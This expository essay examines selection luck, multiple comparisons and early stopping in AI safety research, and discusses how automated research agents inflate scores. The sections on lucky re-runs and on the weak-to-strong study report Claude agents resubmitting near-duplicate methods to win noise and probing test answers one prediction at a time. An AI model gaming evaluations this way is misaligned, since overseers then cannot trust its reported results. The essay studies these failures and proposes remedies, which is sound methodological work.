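*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports a defence's scores both when it was selected and when it was tested again. An automatic tuner searched for a set of prompts that would make a model reject attacks. The chosen set rejected 98.3% of attacks on the data used to choose it and 94% on new material. The scoring method also changed between the two tests. The first method counted any answer containing a marker string as a leak, even if the model quoted the marker while refusing, whereas the second tried to count only genuine leaks.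 That change alone should have raised the score, unless the second method also caught leaks that the first missed. The drop of about 4 points may therefore understate the loss on new material, though the new attacks may also have been harder.

Other papers retest a result using some of the same data. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of steering in story writing, used a 30-seed pilot to choose between two models, then ran 100 seeds on the one where steering had worked. The 100 seeds include all 30 from the pilot, and the paper acknowledges that this is not an independent replication. If the repeated seeds produced the same stories, the average over all 100 would retain 30% of any inflation from the pilot.

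*TARE* (2026) ranks defences against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. The researchers fixed their protocol before running the last eight of their eleven seeds. One reversal in the ranking was statistically significant over all eleven seeds, but on the last eight alone, the estimate pointed the same way and its confidence interval reached zero. Reporting both results lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on the early seeds.

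Some findings do hold up. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) tested which kinds of feedback help small models repair their own code. On 290 cases, two comparisons each showed a net gain of 18 repairs, and both showed 18 again when rerun with entirely new seeds. Outcomes on individual cases changed, and one comparison went from 28 gains and 10 losses to 25 gains and 7 losses. Both runs used the same 290 cases, so the second tests only whether the result depended on the seeds.

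In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested a screen for steering on both new candidates and new text. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into many simpler features that can each serve as a steering direction. Duan trained a predictor on some features, used it to rank others by how cleanly they should steer, and compared the top of the ranking with the bottom on new text. In GPT-2-small, the top features had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer other features. Only the advantage in consistency was clear in Pythia-70M, and only the advantage in disturbing fewer features was clear in Llama-3.1-8B. The latter appeared only in part in Gemma-2-2B. A screen based on predictions can therefore find better candidates, but which property improves depends on the model.

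## When AI agents run the search and see the scores

In the running example, the team fixes all 60 variants before the first run. An AI agent that does research by itself usually proposes a change, tests it and uses the score to decide what to try next. Nobody knows in advance how many variants there will be, and each one depends on the scores of those before it. The formula for the best of *K* independent variants therefore no longer applies, and the inflation can be much larger than it predicts.

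Suppose the hypothetical team hands its search to an agent. The agent makes 60 small changes to the steering vector, one after another, and tests each on the same 100 prompts. It keeps a change if the attack success rate falls and undoes it otherwise. No change affects the average rate over all harmful requests, but each one moves the rate on these 100 prompts up or down by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point. For simplicity, ignore seed noise and assume that the effects add up.

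The agent keeps every change that seems to help. Half of the 60 changes do, by 0.8 points on average, so it reports a total drop of about 24 points, all of which would vanish on new prompts. If it tested the changes separately and kept only the best, it would report a drop of 2.3 points. The difference arises because luck accumulates with each change the agent keeps, whereas a simple screen includes only the luck of the one variant it selects. Real changes overlap and their effects would not fully add up, so 24 points is close to a worst case.

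Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, list three ways such a loop can accept a useless change. It can pick the luckiest of several candidates in one round, it can run so many rounds that a test eventually gives a false positive, and it can tailor later candidates to chance features of the test set. Fresh test data in every round would prevent only the tailoring. Standard corrections for multiple comparisons don't cover tailoring, because they assume the candidates don't depend on the test data.

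Developers usually test on data kept out of training, called a held-out set. If an agent sees its scores on that set and acts on them, the set becomes part of the screen. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) therefore keeps held-out examples, answers and scores away from all later research decisions. If they do guide a revision, the revised method needs fresh held-out data.

But most improvements in machine learning have carried over to new test sets, even though researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, suggest that successful methods can be described in a few words, which leaves little room to fit chance patterns in the test data. They had Claude agents search for good models on eight datasets, then gave fresh agents the training data and a description of the method in at most 32 tokens (short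 pieces of text). The fresh agents largely matched the original performance.

The result changed when agents were given access to the validation data and told to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data, and new agents working from short descriptions could not reproduce the advantage. Ordinary searches may therefore overfit much less than the worst case allows. But most of these validation sets had 5,000 to 50,000 examples, while safety tests often have a few hundred or fewer.

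### Ten alignment failures, 1,601 methods

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of adaptive search applied to safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned Claude agents to fix ten failures in small open models, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the earlier results, wrote a description of a new method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received the method's scores. The system froze each description before any result came in. The five agents shared a leaderboard and could build on each other's code. Across all ten failures, the agents produced 1,601 methods, from 44 for reward hacking to more than 200 for sycophancy.

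A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model and a perfect result. The study combines three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean. The winning methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' figure is "biased upwards" because it comes from the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

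They don't estimate the bias, but a rough calculation gives an idea of its size. It assumes three benchmarks with 200 prompts each, about the study's average, and an untrained model that behaves well on half of them. A method that closes 82% of the gap to perfect behavior, as the winner for deception did, would score 91%, with a standard error of 2.0 points. Since the gap is 50 points wide, the standard error is 4.0% of the gap, or 2.3% after averaging over three benchmarks. If 150 methods each truly closed 82% of the gap, the best-scoring one would appear to close about 6 percentage points more than it did.

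This kind of luck probably adds less than 6 points, because the methods were not equally good and all faced the same prompts. But the estimate leaves out noise from training and any tailoring to the benchmarks. An agent can overfit a benchmark without seeing the test examples, though Chen and colleagues argue that it cannot. The agent in the invented example can decide which changes to keep from the scores alone, without seeing a prompt.

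The geometric mean also magnifies luck on the weakest benchmark. The winner for sycophancy closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, so its total of 26.4% implies about 8% on the third. Closing three more percentage points of the gap there would raise the total by almost three points, compared with one point under an ordinary average. If that benchmark had 200 questions and a gap of 50 points, three more good answers would produce this increase.

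For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 methods, and the team trained each with three seeds. The best human method that passed the capability checks closed 10% of the gap for jailbreaks and 12% for sycophancy, while the agents' winners closed 67% and 26%. Luck cannot plausibly explain the 57-point lead on jailbreaks, but it could explain a good part of the 14-point lead on sycophancy. The humans had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing scores, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

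### Which data chose the winner

The study used three kinds of safety test, and they differ in how much selection luck they let into the reported result.

| Test | Do agents see the scores? | What the researchers choose with it | Selection luck in the chosen method's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing benchmarks | Yes | The leading methods | Largest |
| Held-out benchmark | No | One of the leading methods | Up to about 0.85 standard errors for the best of three |
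| Petri audits | No | Nothing | None |

The agents try to raise their scores on the hill-climbing benchmarks. They never see the held-out benchmark, which tests the same failure on different material. The researchers used it to pick one of the top methods for further testing, so they call it a validation set for that choice. But they also report the held-out score of the leaderboard's top method, which was ranked first without using that score. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the methods did nothing, this would happen about once in a thousand times.

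Petri is an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. No selection in the main experiment used Petri scores. Models trained with the selected methods were safer than untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

The appendices don't report retraining the ten winners on several seeds, although every human idea was trained on three. Anthropic's summary of the study, *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, gives a figure for deception of 82% in the main run and 85% on average over multiple runs. Each of those runs was a new search with its own winner, so the average has the same upward bias. The closest thing to a retest is the trial on larger models, in which the team applied each selected method to another base model. The gains persisted,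 but the team measured them on the same held-out benchmark that had helped to select the methods.

Selection can also favour methods that, by chance, show smaller side effects than they really have. The study rejects a method if it clearly damages general abilities, but with 200 or 300 questions per test, the check only catches drops of roughly 11 to 13 points or more. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winners, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. In a separate week-long search on a 72-billion-parameter model, twelve rejected submissions outscored the winner, and the winner passed the check on refusing harmless requests by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. A method that close to the limit passes only when noise helps it, so its true rate of needless refusals is probably a little higher than measured.

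### Lucky re-runs

After the searches, Chen and colleagues had Claude models check the agents' transcripts for cheating. They confirmed 39 cases among the 1,601 methods. Of these, 26 were lucky re-runs, in which an agent resubmitted the same or nearly the same method in the hope of a higher score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 methods, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported winner.

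Repeating a measurement is good practice if the researcher averages the results, but it inflates the score if a leaderboard keeps only the highest. If an agent submits one useless steering vector ten times, on 3 fresh seeds each time, the vector's best score will be 5.3 points too high on average, the same inflation as from submitting ten different useless vectors.

The share of flagged cases, 2.4%, probably understates how often agents got an extra chance at a lucky score. The monitor looks for attempts to cheat, but an agent also gets another chance when it honestly makes a small change that has no effect. Agents working on the same failure tended to settle on one approach. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same published technique, so noise probably had more influence on their ranking.

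Arcadia Impact, which runs its own automated alignment research, found agents doing this more openly. Its post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes teams of four to six Claude agents that submit a couple of hundred results in a typical run of about 16 hours. In one run, the agents looked for ways to teach a model made-up concepts. One agent decided that the held-out score was mostly noise and made more than ten near-duplicate submissions in a row because the "finalist takes my maximum". The researcher in charge at first reported that the run had gone well.

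In another run, the agents had to improve a blog post that language models graded. They found that the same text could score 5.75 or 3.0, and began to resubmit it. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers asked the agents to try new things, changed the scoring weights and supplied their own version of the post, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. A second run with a different Claude model ended the same way. The researchers note that the task may have encouraged this behaviour because it required arguing for a fixed conclusion.

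In the most successful of the three runs, the agents had to give a model a backdoor that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, then devised harder tests for themselves and found a method that worked. Three cases are too few to show that giving agents a score to maximise makes their research worse, but they suggest that lucky re-runs depend on what the leaderboard rewards.

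### A gap almost closed

An earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave its agents more opportunity to exploit noise. It examined how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

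The agents could submit predictions for the test data as often as they liked and received a score each time. Wen and colleagues write that "essentially our test set is a validation set". In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, used the best-scoring model to train the next generation, and repeated the process. This passes luck on from one generation to the next, much as in the example with 60 small changes.

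Agents also worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the entries where it detected cheating. But without a test on fresh chat data, nobody can tell how much of the 0.97 came from selection.

### Luck or failure to transfer

Wen and colleagues tried the agents' methods on other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. The researchers also adapted a method to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

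As with a change of model between stages, retesting on the original task with fresh data can separate selection luck from failure to transfer, because only an advantage that came from luck disappears in the retest.

The mathematics result is good evidence that the top method's success was not just luck, since luck on the chat data could not have helped it on mathematics. Wen and colleagues did retune settings for the new tasks, which may have introduced a little new selection. The drop to 0.47 on code looks mostly like a failure to transfer. They found that the second method did poorly on code because it relies on the strong model's own untrained judgments, which are much weaker there.

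The production trial is harder to interpret. Anthropic's summary describes the tested method as the most effective one, but the research post identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues attribute the trial's result to a weak signal from the base model and suspect that better prompting would have helped. They may be right, but they did not retest the method on the original task with fresh data, so selection luck could have contributed. The 0.5 points are also the best result from several configurations.

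Chen and colleagues report a clearer case of a gain that failed to transfer. They let one team of agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. After retraining, the winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, so its gain there did not come from one lucky training run. But it closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap on two other benchmarks, a weakness that more seeds on the first benchmark would not have revealed. It closed 69.4% on a fourth.

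### Limiting what the scores give away

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) sorts existing remedies into three groups: correcting for how researchers chose the winner, limiting what repeated testing reveals, and using separate data for choosing and measuring.

Limiting the number of submissions is the simplest option, but it doesn't work very well against re-runs. For equally good variants in the running example, cutting submissions from 100 to 10 only reduces the inflation from 8.7 points to 5.3, and the agent loses most of its search. Caps do more against accumulated luck, which in the example with small changes would fall from 24 points to 4 if the agent made only 10 changes. Wen and colleagues found that caps suppressed cheating only when set as low as about 10 submissions over hundreds of hours. With looser caps, the agents planned their submissions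 more carefully and cheated in the same ways.

Averaging all scores for the same method removes the reward for lucky re-runs. Ten submissions of one vector would be averaged over 30 seeds, with a standard error of 1.1 points, and an agent would gain from repeating a method only if the method was really better than its score. But an agent could change one minor setting and submit the method as new. To guard against this, the team could retest the top three on 10 fresh seeds each and rank them only by the new scores. If all three were equally good, the winner's new score would be about 1.6 points too high.

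Agents may not need numerical scores at all. Bertran and colleagues told theirs only whether a new model beat the best so far, and the search did as well as with full scores or better. This also limits how much the agents can learn about the test set. For the *j*th improvement, with *n* test examples,

error ≤ √( ln(2*N*/δ) / 2*n* )

where *N* is the number of possible sequences of answers up to that point and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails there. With 5,000 examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the bound is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. With 100 prompts, the same bounds would be 17 and 33 points. The real error would usually be much smaller, but nobody could guarantee it.

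Sun and colleagues also return only the decision, and accept a candidate only if it passes a test that becomes stricter as the search goes on. If the search has accepted *p* changes before round *t* and tests *K* candidates per round, each candidate may use up an error chance of

α / [ *t*(*t*+1) · (*p*+1)(*p*+2) · C(*t*−1, *p*) · *K*^(*p*+1) ]

where α is the accepted chance of any false promotion in the whole search, and C(*t*−1, *p*) counts the ways in which the *p* acceptances could fall among the earlier rounds. Take α = 5%, eight candidates per round and half of each allowance for the test itself. In the first round, a candidate could pass by beating the current version on 11 prompts and losing on none. In round 60, after five acceptances, it would need 63 wins and no losses, which is hardly possible with 100 prompts.

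In their own experiment, a language model proposed changes to a data classifier for 200 rounds, with 2,000 or 10,000 test examples. The method made no false promotions, compared with up to 20.7% for the alternatives, and its final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. Even the worst alternative's mistakes apparently did little damage to the end result.

A test set that returns no score to the agents is the safest option and works at any size. It stays unbiased only as long as nobody uses its results to revise the method or choose among methods. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which used data on Quran recitation, found that the difference between agents looked decisive on the score they had optimised but disappeared on held-out data. The paper concludes that reporting only the optimised score favours whichever agent is more willing to game it.

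### Gains that survive an untouched test

People who favour automated research can reply that an inflated reported score matters little if the method also works on a test that nobody used for selection. The recitation study supports them, since its winning program outperformed the existing production system about tenfold on held-out data. The Petri audits also support them, since the agents' methods improved behaviour in newly invented scenarios.

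This is a good argument that the gains are real, but it doesn't show that the headline figures are accurate. For deception, the winner lowered the Petri score from 7.5 to 5.7, which is 28% of the way to the best possible score of 1, whereas it closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. For prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way, compared with 79% on the benchmarks. The scales differ, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, a few points of selection luck could not produce the difference between 28% and 82% for deception. The benchmarks and the audit probably measure somewhat different things.

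The audits also give little reason to prefer the winner to a mid-ranked method. Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the leaderboard for each of these two failures. On deception, a method near the middle scored 5.4, slightly safer than the winner's 5.7, but the difference was well within the margin of error. On prompt injection, the middle method improved by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. Luck near the top of the leaderboard would produce this pattern, but so would benchmarks that stop being informative at high scores, or small models that cannot become much safer.

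In one of the study's experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising the Petri score itself, and no separate audit was left to check the result, so the 65% is the best of many attempts on the measure used to select it. A new audit with different scenarios and a different judge would give a fairer comparison with the released model.

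## Significance tests, many comparisons and stopping rules

Researchers often guard against lucky winners by requiring statistical significance. A significance test starts from the null hypothesis, here that a variant has no effect. The p-value is the chance that a variant with no effect would do at least as well by luck. If it falls below a limit, usually 5%, the team concludes that the variant has an effect. The test doesn't show how large the effect is, and a rule that is good at keeping out useless variants can make the estimates for those that pass less accurate.

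In the running example, a variant passes a one-sided test for a drop in the attack success rate, at the 5% level, if it scores at least 1.645 × 3.46 = 5.7 points. If the steering vector does nothing, each of the 60 variants has a 5% chance of passing, so three pass on average. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%.

### Correcting for sixty tests

Statisticians control two error rates when they run many tests. The family-wise error rate is the chance that at least one useless variant passes. The false discovery rate is the average share of useless variants among those that pass, counted as zero when none do.

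The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate by dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 60 variants, each needs a p-value of at most 0.083%. The correction works no matter how the variants' scores are correlated, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the chances of each error.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and sometimes passes more variants. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5%/60, the next with 5%/59, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit and passes only the variants before it.

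The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. The team again sorts the p-values, but compares the *k*th smallest with a threshold of *k* × 5%/60. It finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, then passes that variant and every variant ranked above it. This procedure is guaranteed to keep the false discovery rate at or below 5% for independent tests and for some common kinds of positive correlation.

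Suppose the six best variants in the screen have these scores:

| Rank | Score in points | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 | 0.050% | 0.083% | 0.083% |
| 2 | 10.5 | 0.122% | 0.085% | 0.167% |
| 3 | 10.0 | 0.195% | 0.086% | 0.250% |
| 4 | 9.3 | 0.363% | 0.088% | 0.333% |
| 5 | 9.2 | 0.396% | 0.089% | 0.417% |
| 6 | 7.1 | 2.020% | 0.091% | 0.500% |

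Bonferroni and Holm pass only the top variant. Benjamini–Hochberg passes the top five if no variant ranked below fifth meets its limit. The fourth variant misses its own limit but passes because the fifth meets its limit.

A screen that only produces a shortlist can let in some useless variants, because the next stage will probably eliminate them. For such a screen, it is more natural to control the false discovery rate, and a rule like "keep the best eight" needs no significance test. Controlling the family-wise error rate makes more sense when the team wants to claim that particular variants work.

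The final test in the running example needs no correction for the 60 variants, because the team tests only one variant, on fresh data. That variant passes if its measured effect is at least 1.645 × 1.90 = 3.1 points. If its true effect is 4 points, it has a 68% chance of passing. A variant with the same true effect would have about a 2% chance of passing the screen if the screen used a Bonferroni correction.

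### The significance filter

The Bonferroni significance threshold of 0.083% corresponds to a score of 10.9 points in the screen. A variant with a true effect of 4 points can reach that score only if chance adds at least 6.9 more. The table shows what happens to this variant under different rules.

| Rule | Score needed | Chance of passing | Average score when it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | none | 100% | 4.0 |
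| 5% for each variant | 5.7 | 31% | 7.9 |
| Bonferroni for 60 variants | 10.9 | 2% | 12.2 |
| Bonferroni, with 12 seeds per variant | 5.4 | 20% | 6.4 |

The correction keeps out useless variants, but a real effect that gets through now looks three times as large as it is. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove that for normally distributed estimates of a given true effect, the average overestimate among significant results grows as the threshold gets stricter and as the standard error increases. They warn that correcting for multiple comparisons, or lowering the usual 5% significance level, can therefore make the winner's curse worse.

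Confidence intervals don't solve this. Van Zwet and Cator also prove that when a test has less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect, the usual 95% interval around a significant result contains the true value less than 95% of the time. The Bonferroni screen is an extreme case, because the interval around a passing score never contains the true effect of 4 points. The interval extends 6.8 points either side of the score, so its lower end is always at least 4.1 points.

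In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) distinguish errors of magnitude, where a significant estimate is too large, from errors of sign, where it points in the wrong direction. The exaggeration ratio is the average factor by which significant estimates overstate the size of the true effect. Their main example is a study of 2,972 people which found that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Other research suggests that any real difference is well under 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, a significant estimate from a study of this size would be 8 times too large on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

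That standard error is almost the same as the 3.5 points in the steering screen, so these figures roughly carry over if the team tests for effects in both directions. If a vector truly raises the attack success rate by 1 point, about a fifth of its significant results would show a decrease. But when a test has an 80% chance of detecting the true effect, Gelman and Carlin put the exaggeration ratio at only 1.12 and the risk of a wrong sign at close to zero.

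*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these two quantities are less useful for designing studies than Gelman and Carlin suggest. It recommends testing against a minimum effect instead of zero, and reporting indices such as the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could have been significant. Safety papers could easily report the critical effect size, and readers who know that no variant could have passed with less than 10.9 points will be less impressed by a reported 12. In a small screen, however, testing against a minimum effect of a 3-point drop would raise the cut-off to 13.9 points and favour lucky results even more.

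When variants differ in quality, a stricter threshold doesn't always increase the overestimate, because it also selects better variants. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million drug trials in which half the drugs did nothing, most of the rest helped modestly and a few helped a great deal. The median overestimate hardly changed as the threshold rose from 2 to 3 standard errors, but fell from about 15 to 11 percentage points at a threshold of 4. The few very effective drugs make up a larger share of those that pass as the threshold rises.

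The running example has no such outliers when the true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. Variants that pass the 5% test then score 7.9 points on average and have an average true effect of 3.4, while those that pass the Bonferroni threshold score 12.4 and have a true effect of 5.3. The Bonferroni threshold selects better variants, but the average score is 2.3 times the average true effect under both tests. Whether a strict threshold improves the estimates therefore depends on whether the search contains a few exceptional interventions, which the team can't know beforehand.

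### When the noise is unknown too

These cut-offs apply only if the team knows that the standard deviation between seeds is 6 points, but a real team has to estimate it. With three seeds per variant, about 13 of the 60 variants will by chance have a measured standard deviation less than half the true value.

The usual remedy is the t-statistic, which divides a variant's average effect by the standard error estimated from its own seeds. The t-test uses a higher threshold because a standard error estimated from few seeds is imprecise. With three seeds, a one-sided 5% test requires a t-statistic of 2.9 instead of 1.6, and the Bonferroni correction for 60 variants requires 24.5 instead of 3.1. To pass the corrected test, a variant with a measured standard deviation of 6 points would have to lower the attack success rate by 85 points, which is impossible if the baseline is below 85%.

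Ranking variants by their t-statistics favours those whose seeds happened to agree. If all 60 variants are useless, the one with the highest t-statistic scores 5.3 points on average, its three seeds have a standard deviation of only about 1.5, and its t-statistic is typically about 6.5. Its score is less inflated than the 8.0 points of the variant with the best average, but it looks far more certain than it is.

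Choosing the variant with the highest t-statistic also gives a worse result than choosing the one with the highest average score. When the true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points and all variants are equally noisy, the true effect of the chosen variant averages 3.0 points under the first method and 4.6 under the second.

The team can do better by pooling the noise estimates from all 60 variants, which gives a standard deviation accurate to within about 6%. The Bonferroni cut-off then becomes 11.1 points, close to the 10.9 that would apply if the noise were known. Pooling assumes that the variants are about equally noisy. A training recipe that fails badly on one seed in five would break this assumption, and the pooled figure would make its results look more reliable than they are.

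### Adding seeds until the result is significant

A team may also test one variant repeatedly as the data come in, running a few seeds, checking for significance, and adding more seeds if the result falls just short. Each check adds another chance of a false positive. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* reports Armitage and colleagues' standard 1969 calculation. With a nominal 5% false positive rate and equally spaced checks, the actual rate is 14% after five checks, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. The hypothetical team would be in the five-check case if it tested its final variant after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 seeds and stopped at the first significant result.

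The error rate grows more slowly than with separate variants because each check reuses the earlier data. Five independent tests would give an error rate of 23%.

Researchers often don't regard it as cheating to check their results before deciding whether to collect more data. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known study of "power posing" whose lead author later disavowed the finding. The researchers had run about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking the effect along the way, and the lead author wrote that this had seemed like a way to save money. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

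The simplest way to correct for repeated checks is to plan them and make each one stricter. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated that ten unadjusted checks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and that a limit of 1.07% at each check brings it back to 5%. A design with the same limit at every check is called a Pocock design. The O'Brien–Fleming design instead starts with a very strict limit and ends with one close to that of an ordinary test.

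Suppose the team extends its final test to 12 seeds and checks after 4, 8 and 12. With two-sided tests at an overall level of 5%, a variant needs these scores in points to pass:

| Design | After 4 seeds | After 8 seeds | After 12 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 5.9 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Pocock | 6.9 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.5 |

Pocock makes an early stop more likely. O'Brien–Fleming costs almost nothing if the test runs to the end.

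### Alpha spending

Both designs require the team to fix the number and timing of checks in advance. Alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, relaxes this. "Alpha" is the accepted chance of a false positive, and the method treats it as a budget:

1. Before the test, the team chooses the total budget, such as 5%, and a function that gives how much of it may be used by the time any given share of the data has arrived.
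2. At each check, the team works out what share of the planned data it has and how much new budget the function releases.
3. It sets the threshold so that a useless variant that has not passed before would pass now with exactly that extra probability.
4. If the variant passes, the test ends. Otherwise the team collects more data, and the last check uses up whatever remains.

With two equally spaced checks, an O'Brien–Fleming-like spending function allots only 0.3 percentage points of the 5% false-positive rate to the halfway check, which leaves a significance threshold of 4.9% for the final check. A Pocock-like function allots 3.1 points to the halfway check and leaves a final threshold of 2.8%.

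The team can move or add checks and recalculate the thresholds, as long as the results don't influence that decision. For example, it can check early because a machine became free, but the guarantee no longer holds if it checks early because the first seeds looked good.

Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, tested a related design on about 2,000 experiments at Meta. The design let experiments stop early for success or for lack of promise, which cut their average length from 14 days to 8 while keeping the false positive rate near its target. The team found two practical difficulties that would also affect safety tests.

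A new day of data mostly came from the same users, so it contained less information than a day with new users would. Ignoring this makes the thresholds too lenient. Reusing the same prompts with new seeds causes the same problem. If reused prompts add a standard deviation of 3 points to the 6 points of seed noise, as in an earlier version of the running example, ten seeds give only as much information as 3.6 fully independent runs.

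The other is that people don't always stop when the rule requires it. If a team continues with a variant after a signal to abandon it, the variant gets extra chances to pass that the calculation didn't include. Perini and colleagues suggest having an automated agent enforce the rule.

### Tests that allow any number of checks

Anytime-valid tests remain correct no matter how often researchers check the data or why they stop collecting it. These tests are based on e-values. Ramdas and colleagues define an e-value as a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical reforms, describes e-values as a bettor's winnings against the null hypothesis.

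A safety team could build one by starting with an imaginary stake of 1 unit and sending each new, randomly drawn harmful prompt to both the steered and the original model. The stake grows by a quarter if only the original model complies, shrinks by a quarter if only the steered model complies, and otherwise stays the same.

When the vector does nothing, wins and losses are equally likely, and the average result of a decided prompt is 0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 1. The bet is fair, so no strategy for stopping can make money on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits how often a gambler gets rich by luck:

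chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

For an error rate of 5%, the team declares an effect if the stake ever reaches 20. Twenty wins and five losses are just enough, since 1.25²⁰ × 0.75⁵ = 20.6. An ordinary one-sided test, run once after 25 decided prompts, would need only 18 wins. The team needs two more here because it can check after every prompt.

The size of the bet affects how quickly the evidence grows, and the best size depends on the unknown effect. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) therefore averages the winnings of five gamblers who bet between 3% and 50% of their money each time. An average of e-values is also an e-value, even if they are correlated, so e-values are convenient for comparing models on the same questions. For 60 variants, a Bonferroni correction raises the required e-value from 20 to 1,200. A gambler who bets a quarter of their money each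 time would then need 32 wins in a row, compared with 14 for a single variant.

Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally good models and checked their ranking 200 times during an evaluation. Standard methods designed for a single check produced at least one false statement about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for their anytime-valid method, which allows for repeated checks. The method also lets an evaluator stop testing a model once its position is clear. On a general-knowledge test, they needed only 6.2% of the full evaluation to determine whether each of 395 language models belonged in the top three. A safety team could use the same approach to drop hopeless variants early.

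The freedom to stop at any time is less useful when a test has a fixed deadline. Perini and colleagues point out that an anytime-valid test reserves part of its error budget for data that will never be collected, so a design with planned checks is more efficient. E-values are more useful when AI agents decide for themselves when to run another seed, because nobody can list their checks beforehand. Each update to the e-value must still use new data, and the error guarantee doesn't cover an agent that rewrites the variant after seeing the results.

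### Why an early stop inflates the estimate

All these methods control how often a useless variant passes, but they don't make the measured effect accurate when a test stops early, because a test is most likely to stop when luck has pushed the score up. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) notes that an average taken at such an "optimistic" stopping time is always too high in expectation. The same bias arises when the test uses e-values.

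In the 12-seed test, a variant truly worth 4 points has a 17% chance of passing after 4 seeds under the Pocock design, and its average score when it does is 8.5 points. Under O'Brien–Fleming, it passes that early less than 2% of the time, with an average score of 11.5 points in those cases. A more cautious stopping rule therefore makes early stops rarer, but the scores overestimate the variant's true value by more when they occur.

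In Liu and Garrison's simulation, when a typical trial stopped early, the drug's true benefit was roughly two-thirds of the benefit observed at that point. The median overestimate was 15 percentage points, compared with 5 points for significant results from the same trials run to completion. Very large trials that stopped early had a median overestimate of 2 points, so the amount of data mattered more than the early stop itself.

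Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. Robertson and colleagues explain that trials that do not stop early underestimate the effect somewhat, so the average error over all trials is small, and that several researchers consider the bias negligible when a review combines many trials. But this averaging does not help someone who reads a single safety paper about a test that stopped after four seeds. Corrections exist, but only three of 46 sequential trials in leading medical journals that stopped early reported using one.

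The team can avoid the bias by running all 12 seeds even if the variant passes after four, and by reporting the final average whatever it is. It would use the early result only to decide what to work on next.

### A set of plausible winners

A variant can pass a test against zero without being the best one. Multiple comparisons with the best is a method for assessing which variants could be the best. It returns a set that contains the truly best variant with a chosen probability, usually 95%.

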